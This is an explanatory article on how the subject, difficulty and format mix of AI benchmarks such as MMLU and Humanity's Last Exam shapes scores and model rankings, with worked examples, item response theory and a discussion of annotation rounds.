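# Subject, difficulty and format imbalance in AI benchmarks, and how multi-round annotation tries to correct it

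## What a benchmark samples and what balance can mean

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score AI models. Each item comes with a reference answer or, if more than one answer could be correct, a scoring rule, such as a set of tests that computer code must pass. An evaluator gives every item to a model, checks each response against the reference answer or rule, and usually reports the share of items the model got right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products.

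MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, is a typical case. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes it as about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected by hand from free online sources. Other benchmarks use other formats, or forms of response. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, requires a short answer that the model must produce itself, and some benchmarks require an essay or a working program. In every format, scores come from a table with one row for each model and one column for each item, where each box records how that model did on that item. A model's score reduces its row to a single number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. The lab's matrix for MMLU-Pro, a harder descendant of MMLU, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns.

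Items also carry labels, which record their subject, their difficulty, and whether they are clear enough to have one right answer. The people or models that assign these labels are called annotators. When two annotators label the same item differently, another person or a panel may settle the label, which is called adjudication. Teams often judge their labels by how much annotators agree. The better measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, are chance-corrected, meaning that they subtract the agreement that the annotators' label frequencies would produce by chance. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that even when annotators agree, they can all be misreading the concept in the same way.

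### The items are a sample

People usually read an MMLU score as evidence of something wider than performance on its 16,000 questions, such as general knowledge or skill at reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. It describes the items as a sample from a much larger set that the builders could have used.

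Benchmark builders can choose their sample of tasks in several ways. They can define the whole space of tasks and pick from it at random, or pick deliberately to cover its parts. They can filter a large existing collection by a stated rule. Or they can use whatever is already available, which is called convenience sampling and has side effects that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that work out neatly on paper, so a benchmark made of them contains almost no awkward arithmetic, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

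Two benchmarks can also sample the same ability very differently. GSM8K and FrontierMath are both presented as measures of mathematical capability, but FrontierMath's problems are far harder. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* distinguishes the construct (the ability an evaluator wants to know about), the distribution (a way of generating tasks that the evaluator accepts as measuring that ability), and the set (the finite list of items in the current test).

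The usual error bars on a score cover only the uncertainty in generalizing from the set of items to the distribution they represent. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US standards agency NIST of its work on benchmark statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If nine in ten items are easy, then nine in ten of the similar questions are easy too, so a larger benchmark with the same mix gives a more precise estimate without correcting the imbalance.

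### The score as a weighted sum

A benchmark's items fall into cells, each a combination of one subject, one difficulty level and one format, such as hard short-answer chemistry. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) similarly represents a benchmark as a distribution over attributes of its items, including subject and answer format. A benchmark's composition is the actual proportion of its items in each cell.

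Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items, of which $n_c$ fall in cell $c$, and a model answers $k_c$ of those correctly. Its score is the total number of correct answers divided by $N$. Grouping the answers by cell gives

$$S = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{k_c}{n_c} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

where $w_c$ is the cell's share of the items and $p_c$ is the model's accuracy within the cell. This is plain bookkeeping and rests on no assumption about how models work. But it splits the score into a part that belongs to the model (the accuracies) and a part that the benchmark's builders chose (the shares), and a published score shows neither part separately.

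Suppose a benchmark has two cells, easy multiple-choice history and hard short-answer chemistry. Model A gets 90% of the history items and 40% of the chemistry items right. If history makes up 80% of the benchmark, A scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If the two cells have equal shares, A scores 65%, even though its accuracy in each cell is the same.

The mix of subjects can also change rankings. Suppose model B scores 80% in history and 60% in chemistry. On the history-heavy benchmark, B scores 76% and A scores 80%. With equal shares, B scores 70% and A scores 65%. The two models tie when history makes up two thirds of the items, and A leads when its share is larger.

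The effect of changing the mix depends on how much a model's accuracy differs between cells. Moving a tenth of the benchmark from history to chemistry lowers A's score by five points, because A's accuracies in the two cells are 50 points apart, but lowers B's by only two. A model with the same accuracy in every cell would get the same score from any mix. Changing the mix can distort scores without changing the ranking. It can reverse a ranking only if each model is more accurate than the other in some cell, so if A beat B in both cells, no mix could put B ahead.

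The weights need not follow the item counts. A pooled score is the share of all items answered correctly, so subjects with more items count for more. A subject-averaged score is the plain mean of the accuracies in each subject, so every subject counts equally. On the history-heavy benchmark, the same answers give model A a pooled score of 80% and a subject-averaged score of 65%. Averaging by subject doesn't correct the mix of items within a subject, such as a chemistry set in which nearly all the items are hard. A cell with no items has no accuracy to weight, so its $p_c$ is unknown.

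### Three targets for balance

To call a benchmark imbalanced is to compare its composition with some other set of proportions that it ought to have. That is its target mix, and there are at least three reasonable candidates:

- equal shares for every category;
- shares that match real use;
- shares that best separate the models under comparison.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A tutoring service is choosing between two models and can afford a mathematics benchmark of 300 items. Of the questions its pupils ask, 90% are arithmetic, 5% are algebra and 5% are geometry proofs. The models' accuracies are as follows.

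| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Geometry proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 10% |

Each target mix gives a different benchmark. The last column shows the gap between the two models with its standard error, which is the typical error due to which items of each kind the builders happened to pick, assuming the models' mistakes are independent.

| Target mix | Arithmetic / algebra / proofs | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
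|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 / 100 / 100 items | 49.7% | 55.0% | B ahead by 5.3 ± 2.8 points |
| Real use | 270 / 15 / 15 items | 91.6% | 89.0% | A ahead by 2.6 ± 1.7 points |
| Best separation | 0 / 300 / 0 items | 40.0% | 60.0% | B ahead by 20.0 ± 4.0 points |

Equal shares suit an evaluator who wants a profile of a model's abilities and has no particular user in mind. Small subjects get enough items to measure, and no subject dominates. But what counts as equal depends on how the builders define the categories. If they split algebra into two topics in a benchmark that had three, algebra's share rises from a third to half. Wolfe notes that MMLU-Pro merges MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 broader domains. A mix that is even across the 57 will generally be uneven across the 14.

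If a benchmark matches real use, its score estimates how often the model will be right in deployment. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter on design defines an evaluator's goal as a sum over tasks of the model's performance times a weight for how much each task matters, with uniform weights as the simplest special case. The weight might be the probability that the task comes up in deployment. It could also reflect stakes, since a medical service may care more about a rare emergency than about a hundred routine queries. Real use also differs between applications. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* has users declare a target composition for their own application, and its examples include an English legal chatbot and a guide to traditional Korean arts.

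The third target puts the items where they tell the evaluator most about which model is stronger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* gives the standard result for the Rasch model, a simple statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The information from one item is

$$I = P(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $P$ is one half. At 99% it is about 0.01, so an arithmetic item tells the tutoring service roughly a twenty-fifth as much about model A as a perfectly matched item would. The proofs are too hard to be of much use, and both models do equally badly on them. That leaves algebra, and the all-algebra benchmark indeed gives by far the clearest gap, at five times its standard error.

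The all-algebra benchmark also picks the wrong model for the service. Model A is better at arithmetic, which is most of what the pupils ask about, but the benchmark doesn't measure arithmetic. The error comes from the Rasch model's assumption that a single ability determines performance on every item. If that were true, a model that was better at algebra would also be better at arithmetic, and the most informative items would rank the models correctly for every use. Models A and B have different strengths, so the assumption fails, and even a very confident result in algebra is a poor guide to other subjects. The most informative items also change as the models improve. Once both models get 95% in algebra, each algebra item yields less than a fifth of the maximum information, and the evaluator has to find harder ones.

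So a benchmark is balanced or imbalanced only relative to a stated target. The 270 arithmetic items accurately represent the pupils' questions, but they outweigh algebra and proofs in any general profile, and they waste most of the budget if the aim is to tell the models apart. Choosing a target and reaching it through quotas and weights are practical questions covered later.

### Wrong labels and missing items

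A benchmark can miss its target through label errors or composition errors. In a label error, an item is described wrongly, as when annotators mark a hard item as easy or file a statistics question under economics. In a composition error, the items are in the wrong proportions, for instance because the builders collected very few hard ones, though the labels may all be correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* calls the extreme case, where whole parts of an ability are missing, construct underrepresentation. One of its examples is a benchmark of coding ability that contains only function-completion tasks, with nothing on debugging or code review. The lab attributes such gaps largely to convenience sampling, which takes place before any annotator sees an item.

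Wrong subject or difficulty labels distort breakdowns by subject or difficulty, and any weighting that relies on them. They do not change the pooled score, which does not use those labels, whereas a wrong reference answer does change it by causing right answers to be marked wrong.

Difficulty labels need care because "hard" has two meanings. Rated difficulty is how hard annotators judge an item to be. Observed difficulty is how often a stated group of people or models fails it. Observed difficulty depends on the group, so a chemistry question can be easy for chemists, hard for historians and somewhere in between for a given set of models. A rating that is right about one group may therefore be wrong about another.

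Multi-round annotation means labelling or reviewing items in two or more passes, where later passes use the results of earlier ones. A team might have annotators label every item, then send those with disagreements or suspect answers back for another opinion or for adjudication, though the process varies a good deal.

Suppose a team wants equal numbers of easy and hard items and has a benchmark with 50 items labeled easy and 50 labeled hard. A second round of annotation finds that 30 of the "hard" items are in fact easy. If a model correctly answers 90% of the truly easy items and 40% of the truly hard ones, correcting the labels lowers its score on hard items from 70% to 40%, while its overall score stays at 80%. The second round therefore corrects the scores by difficulty and also reveals that the benchmark is unbalanced, with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones.

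If a review finds that a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, further rounds of labelling will not balance it. The team can write 60 new hard items, discard 60 easy ones and keep a benchmark of 40, or keep all 100 and count each hard item four times as much as an easy one. With that weighting, half of the score depends on 20 questions. If the review finds no hard items, the team can only balance the benchmark by writing new ones.

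## Uneven coverage of subjects

Benchmarks usually become uneven while their builders are gathering questions, before annotators label them. Questions in some subjects cost much less to find, write and mark than questions in others, so a team with a limited budget ends up with more of them.

### Exams, websites and older benchmarks

Benchmark questions are easiest to collect in subjects that already have written exams. Schools, universities and licensing bodies publish exams with answer keys, so a team can quickly collect thousands of questions in mathematics or medicine. Few written exams cover running a meeting or looking after a garden, so a team that wants to test those skills has to write the questions and answers itself.

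MMLU's questions came from free websites, so its 57 subjects are ones for which such questions existed. If the questions were split evenly, each subject would have about 280, and a score of 50% on a subject would have a standard error of three percentage points. Scores on subjects with fewer questions would be less precise.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, and recorded where each team got its items. New items written by hand appear in 43.3% of the benchmarks, items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, material from human exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and items generated by language models in 31.2%. These figures overlap because two thirds of the benchmarks mix sources. Reusing items carries an old imbalance into a new benchmark, so a team that borrows from a benchmark with few chemistry questions also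 starts with few.

The reviewers also recorded how each team chose its items.

| Way of choosing items | Used at all | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted (deliberately covering parts of a defined task space) | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| By criterion (filtering a larger set by a rule) | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience (taking what is readily available) | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random (from a defined task space) | 17.1% | 7.0% |

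The 39.3% combines the benchmarks that relied solely on convenience sampling with the 27.0% that used it in part. Elsewhere, the paper gives 27.0% as the overall share, so the true figure could be that low. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52.

Random sampling reproduces the subject mix of the task space a team has defined, and fewer than one benchmark in five uses it. Targeted sampling can also reproduce that mix if the team picks its targets by subject, but a team can instead target something else, such as news stories on which sources disagree, and leave the subjects to chance. The review therefore shows that most teams had no procedure that would guarantee a particular subject mix, but it didn't measure how uneven their subjects were.

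Like exams, websites limit which topics a benchmark covers. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 30 widely used benchmarks and found that 13 were based on some kind of web source. Most of those that test encyclopedic knowledge rely on Wikipedia. For one of them, SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, so topics without an article were left out. Kraft and colleagues also looked up the people and places mentioned in 20 of the benchmarks, and found skews by gender, religion and region in many of them. A large set of questions on a broad subject such as history may therefore still cover only part of it.

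### Contributors and their rewards

A team that collects new questions instead of reusing existing exams depends on whoever is willing to write them. For half of the 30 benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues studied, the builders hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Others used colleagues and co-authors because they were available. Only 15 of the 30 papers give any criteria for choosing annotators. Crowdworkers can write good questions about everyday life or about an article they are given, but questions about advanced chemistry have to be written by chemists. A team of computer scientists will probably find it easier to recruit other computer scientists.

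The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, set out to make Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) a very hard academic benchmark with broad coverage of subjects, so they had to attract many experts. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions supplied its 2,500 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

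The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Both rewards depended on question quality and had no subject quotas, which encouraged contributors to write wherever they could produce a good question fastest. They had no financial reason to fill a gap in, say, law or engineering. Co-authorship on a machine-learning paper is also worth more to a researcher in computer science or mathematics than to most historians. But the organizers were seeking mathematics on purpose, so it is hard to know how much these incentives mattered. Phan and colleagues write that HLE emphasizes "world-class mathematics problems" because they test reasoning that is useful in many fields.

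### Answers that are easy to check

Testing dozens of models on thousands of questions requires automatic marking, which is easier in some subjects than others. A program can check the result of a calculation against a reference answer, but judging an interpretation of a poem takes a skilled reader, and two skilled readers may disagree. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% use it exclusively.

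HLE's rules for contributors reflect this preference. Its organizers banned open-ended questions, subjective interpretation and anything about what is ethical. They told reviewers to give the lowest score to requests for a proof, an explanation or a theory. These rules exclude most of the work philosophers do, while in mathematics they exclude proofs but still leave plenty of research-level problems with short answers.

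The rules also affect which parts of a subject are tested. One HLE ecology question is about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and one on the Hebrew Bible requires a list of the closed syllables in one verse of a psalm. Both need expertise, but neither involves explaining why a species is declining or what a psalm means. A benchmark could increase the humanities to a quarter of its questions and still not test argument or interpretation.

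HLE's organizers rejected questions that existing models could answer, which may have favoured some subjects over others. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and the organizers and reviewers cut them to the final 2,500. The published subject shares describe only that final set, so they can't show whether mathematicians submitted more questions or had a larger share accepted.

### Labels that contributors choose

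To measure how unevenly a benchmark covers subjects, someone has to assign each question to a subject. HLE's organizers let contributors pick a subject or name a new one, which resulted in more than a hundred subjects. The most popular include artificial intelligence, machine learning, data science and statistics, and a question about training a classifier could reasonably go under any of the four. Biochemistry, also popular, could go under either biology or chemistry when the organizers merge the subjects into broader categories.

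Borderline choices like these matter most for small categories. Chemistry makes up 7% of HLE, or about 175 questions. Relabeling 50 biochemistry questions from biology to chemistry would raise chemistry's share to 9%, and could noticeably change a model's chemistry score and any average across subjects. A second annotator working from the same list of subjects could make the labels more consistent.

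### What mathematics does to HLE scores

The two organizations and their contributors published a later version of the paper in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It gives the share of questions in each of eight categories. Mathematics has 41%, nearly four times as much as the next largest category, whereas equal shares would be 12.5% each. The paper acknowledges that mathematics and the sciences are more heavily represented than other fields.

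Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the questions that don't need an image. The scores, from early 2025, are now dated, but they are broken down by category, which shows the effect of the subject mix. The table compares two reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini (high), run at high effort, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

| Category | Share of all HLE questions | o3-mini (high) | DeepSeek-R1 |
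|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| **Pooled score** | | **13.4%** | **8.5%** |
| **Mean of the eight categories** | | **10.0%** | **8.5%** |

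On the pooled score, o3-mini leads by 4.9 points. Equal weights for the eight categories give:

$$\text{o3-mini: } \frac{79.9}{8} \approx 10.0 \qquad \text{DeepSeek-R1: } \frac{68.3}{8} \approx 8.5$$

o3-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1 shrinks from 4.9 points to about 1.5. Mathematics makes up about 45% of the text-only questions, a little more than its share of the whole benchmark, and o3-mini is 9.5 points ahead in that subject. Mathematics therefore accounts for about 4.3 points of the original lead. DeepSeek-R1's average hardly changes because its mathematics score is close to its score on everything else.

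Before reading much into the smaller lead, it is worth checking how many questions it rests on. The table of results gives only percentages, but all eight models' engineering scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 62. DeepSeek-R1's 14.5% is 9 correct answers, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.145 \times 0.855}{62}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. On engineering DeepSeek-R1 leads by 8 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so luck could easily explain the difference.

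The category mean gives the 62 engineering questions as much weight as nearly a thousand in mathematics. They account for almost half of the variance in DeepSeek-R1's mean, though they are only 3% of the text-only questions. Without engineering, o3-mini scores 10.5% and DeepSeek-R1 7.7%, so the lead nearly doubles to 2.8 points. If we work out the other category sizes in the same way and treat the two models' mistakes as independent, o3-mini leads by 1.5 ± 1.1 points on the category mean and 4.9 ± 0.9 on the pooled score. The data clearly show that o3-mini was better on HLE's own mix of questions, but they don't settle which model was better when all categories count equally.

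An equal mix of subjects is not automatically fairer. HLE's organizers partly wanted to measure advanced mathematical reasoning, and for that purpose a benchmark with 41% mathematics may be close to the target. Equal weighting also gives "Other", a leftover category, as much influence as all of biology and medicine. But someone who takes a single HLE score as a measure of expert knowledge across academic subjects would probably not guess how much of it is mathematics.

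Models have improved greatly since these tests. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the later version of the paper, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in one year. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for the company's latest public model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These models could use tools, unlike those of early 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

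A model can have a high pooled score and still be weak in one subject. If mathematics is 41% of the questions, a model could in principle score 74.2% by getting all the mathematics right and 56% of everything else, or by getting everything else right and 37% of the mathematics. Real models are unlikely to be at either extreme, but the pooled score alone can't rule them out.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation. Its current index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, instead includes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. This even split doesn't guarantee a balance between subjects, since the reasoning half could consist mostly of mathematics and the knowledge half could lean towards biology.

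### Gaps inside a subject

Even when a subject has its full share of questions, those questions can leave out most of what a user cares about. For example, a benchmark labelled "poetry" might contain no haiku. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding such gaps. The user enters a use case, such as "organic chemistry" or "programming in Python", and a language model writes three sample questions that would test it. The tool then searches roughly 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for the most similar ones, and filters out results that are clearly off topic.

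Changing the search from "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduced the number of relevant items. A high score in programming may therefore mostly reflect performance in Python, and would be much weaker evidence for someone whose company writes its software in Go. A question set called Hindu Knowledge similarly covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of the sacred texts. Checking the subject labels would not reveal either gap, because every item is labeled correctly.

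The tool is better at finding items than at showing that none exist. On subject searches, a language model judged 89% of the tool's top 20 results at least partly relevant, compared with 30% of items picked at random. That share fell to 56% for specific applications such as winter gardening. The tool's recall, which measures how much of the relevant material it finds, was only 0.42 on subject searches. Diddee and colleagues attribute this largely to overlapping subjects, such as high-school and college chemistry, where a relevant result can count as a miss. Still, a search that returns nothing is a reason to look further, and only reading the items can confirm that a topic is missing.

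Finer labels would make such gaps easier to see, but would leave few questions under each label. HLE has 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects, so the average subject has fewer than 25. If a model gets about half of 25 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With so few questions, a benchmark can include a topic but can't measure a model's skill in it with much precision.

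### Whether the mix changes rankings

One could still doubt that uneven coverage matters, on the grounds that strong models tend to be strong in most subjects and so would rank about the same whatever the mix.

The HLE results from early 2025 mostly support this. Ranking the eight models by pooled score or by the mean of their eight category scores gives the same order for 27 of the 28 pairs. In the remaining pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.6% to 4.3% on the pooled score but trails it by 4.1% to 5.1% on the category mean. Neither lead is much larger than its standard error, so the reversal could be due to chance.

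But those eight models were easy to rank. The best scored nearly six times as high as the worst, and a moderate change in the weights could not close most of the gaps. Buyers more often have to choose between models with similar scores. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes on a scale like the one used in chess. When models are this close overall, a modest difference in their strengths can decide which comes first.

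Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, reports the scores of leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. An index that gave enough extra weight to software engineering would have put Fable 5.1 first.

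Diddee and colleagues found a larger reversal with questions about Hinduism. Some models that ranked near the top on the multiple-choice Hindu Knowledge set fell almost to the bottom on related items from another benchmark, HellaSwag. Models can therefore rank very differently on two sets of questions about the same topic. But the HellaSwag items involve completing a passage, so the format changed along with the content, and the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the subject matter.

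The evidence supports a narrower version of the objection. Changing the subject mix rarely reorders models whose overall scores are far apart, but it can reorder models with close scores when their strengths differ. Even an unchanged ranking can mislead a specialist. On HLE, o3-mini scored 13.4% overall, more than twice its score in the humanities and social sciences, where DeepSeek-R1 got twice as many questions right as o3-mini did. A history department choosing between the two would have wanted the comparison in those subjects, even though it was based on only about 190 questions.

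The mix also affects what developers gain by improving their models. Given HLE's subject shares, a ten-point improvement in mathematics adds 4.1 points to the pooled score, while the same improvement in engineering adds 0.4. A lab that wants a higher HLE score therefore gains about ten times as much from improving its model's mathematics as from improving its engineering by the same amount, whether or not its users need better mathematics.

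## Uneven spread of difficulty

A benchmark that covers every subject in the right proportions can still compare models badly if nearly all its items are too easy or too hard for them. If two models get 97% of an easy chemistry set right, their scores can't show which would do better on harder chemistry.

The simplest measure of observed difficulty is the failure rate, the share of a given group that gets an item wrong. If 5 of 20 models miss a question, its failure rate in that group is 25%.

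Failure rates from small groups of models are imprecise. If the 20 models are a random sample from a larger population, a failure rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since models from the same developer often make similar mistakes.

### The two-parameter model

A failure rate reflects both the item and the group that took it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to separate the two. The family includes the Rasch model, which uses only ability and difficulty. The two-parameter model also lets items differ in how sharply they distinguish strong models from weak ones:

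$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a model answers the item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The other symbols are:

- $\theta$ (theta), the model's ability;
- $b$, the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, so that a model with $\theta = b$ has a 50% chance of success;
- $a$, the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes $b$.

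Only the gap between $\theta$ and $b$ matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Statisticians often put zero at the average ability of the models in the data. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

Suppose two models have abilities of 2.0 and 2.5, and every item has $a = 1$. Their chances of success on three items are as follows.

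| Item | Weaker model (θ = 2.0) | Stronger model (θ = 2.5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, b = −1 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 points |
| Well matched, b = 2.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 points |
| Very hard, b = 5.5 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 1.8 points |

The well-matched item separates the models by about seven times as much as the easy one. If both kinds of item were equally noisy, replacing one well-matched item would take about 47 easy ones, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. About seven are enough, because both models nearly always succeed on easy items, which makes the variance per item about seven times smaller. To separate these two models by two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 130 well-matched items or 900 easy ones, if the models' mistakes are independent.

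The formula for information gives the same answer. The Rasch version is $P(1-P)$, which for a model midway between these two is 0.25 on the well-matched item and 0.036 on the easy one. The two-parameter version multiplies this by $a^2$, where $a$ is the item's discrimination, so doubling $a$ quadruples the information from a well-matched item.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the maximum, so that large differences in ability produce small differences in score. On a benchmark made entirely of items at $b = -1$, a model that improves from an ability of −1 to 0 gains 23 points, from 50% to 73%. A model that improves by the same amount from 3 to 4 gains about one point, from 98% to 99%, so progress would seem to have almost stopped if judged by the score alone.

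A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where nearly every model fails nearly every item. HLE had one at release, when GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, a gap smaller than its standard error of about half a percentage point. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Most benchmarks mix items of different difficulty, and a minority of the items can account for most of the score gap between two models. If 80% of a benchmark's items are at $b = -1$ and 20% are at $b = 2.25$, the two models in the table score 3.9 points apart, and the harder 20% account for almost two thirds of that gap. The easy items add little to the comparison, but they raise both scores and make the models look more alike.

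Ceiling effects seem to be common. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They used a four-parameter version of the model:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

The new parameter $c$ is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, for instance by guessing, and $d$ is the highest chance that a very strong model can reach. With $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, the model reduces to the two-parameter one. Zhou and colleagues estimated that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have abilities well above 3.0. With $a = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, a model at 3.0 would get an item at 1.0 right 88% of the time. When they dropped the weaker models from the comparison, the typical spread of scores fell from about 21 points to about 3. Those models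 are now old, so today's models are probably even closer to the ceiling on the same items.

The analysis may understate how hard some items are. A strong model could fail an item because of a high difficulty $b$ or a low maximum $d$, and the answers of 12 models give little basis for telling which. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific theorems, are among the three hardest benchmarks in the analysis and have the two lowest average values of $d$. Zhou and colleagues attribute low values of $d$ to vague or badly designed questions. But a sound question that is too hard for all 12 models could also get a low $d$. If that happened here, these benchmarks leave more room for models to improve than the estimates of $b$ suggest.

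### Difficulty and rankings on three knowledge benchmarks

Easy items waste effort but don't necessarily change which model ranks first. *Empirical Study on Data Attributes Insufficiency of Evaluation Benchmarks for LLMs* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far rankings depend on difficulty and two other properties. The study used MMLU and two Chinese benchmarks of academic knowledge, M3KE and CMMLU, each divided into humanities, social sciences and STEM.

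The study split 60 models into two groups. The results of 20 models determined how difficult each question was, and the results of the other 40 determined the rankings. This separation is a strength of the design. If the same models had been used for both, their scores on hard questions would automatically have been low, since a question counts as hard only when those models fail it.

Liu and colleagues then changed the set of questions in three steps:

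1. They grouped questions on similar topics with a clustering program and sampled from every topic.
2. They asked GPT-4 whether pairs of questions on the same topic tested the same concept, and removed the repeats.
3. They evened out the number of questions at each level of difficulty.

After each step they ranked the 40 models again and compared the new ranking with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

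| Benchmark and subjects | Topics found | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3KE humanities | 119 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| M3KE social sciences | 224 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| M3KE STEM | 271 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| CMMLU humanities | 80 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| CMMLU social sciences | 117 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| CMMLU STEM | 97 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
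| MMLU humanities | 200 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| MMLU social sciences | 78 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| MMLU STEM | 228 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.991 |

The number of topics in a group mostly reflects its number of questions, since topics average between 23 and 31 questions in all nine groups. MMLU's social sciences have about a third as many topics as its STEM subjects, but this isn't good evidence that their coverage is narrower.

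All the correlations are very high. Evening out the difficulty in CMMLU's humanities increased the models' total movement in the ranking from 36 places to 64, which is still an average of fewer than two places for each of the 40 models. Liu and colleagues interpret each fall in correlation as a sign that the benchmark's builders neglected that property. However, removing any questions makes a ranking less precise and tends to lower its correlation with the original. The study doesn't compare its results with the effect of removing the same number of questions at random, which a fair test would do.

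### Rankings from hard questions alone

Liu and colleagues found much larger changes when they ranked the models on one level of difficulty at a time. They put each question into one of six levels according to how many of the 20 grading models got it right. The easiest level has more than 15 correct answers, and each further level covers a band of about three fewer. "Easy" combines the two easiest levels, "normal" the next three, and "hard" is the last level, with at most 3 of the 20 models correct. (A diagram in the paper also counts the second-hardest level as hard.)

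| Benchmark and subjects | Easy only | Normal only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3KE humanities | 0.946 | 0.982 | 0.712 |
| M3KE social sciences | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.721 |
| M3KE STEM | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.669 |
| CMMLU humanities | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.698 |
| CMMLU social sciences | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.682 |
| CMMLU STEM | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.658 |
| MMLU humanities | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.409 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.447 |
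| MMLU STEM | 0.689 | 0.699 | 0.427 |

Liu and colleagues argue that hard questions have little influence on the original ranking in the Chinese benchmarks because there are few of them. This argument can't explain the MMLU results, where all three difficulty levels correlate fairly poorly with the original ranking, because the levels can't all be scarce. Liu and colleagues instead take the MMLU figures as evidence that its difficulty is well balanced. They therefore treat a low correlation as a sign of scarcity in the Chinese benchmarks but of balance in MMLU.

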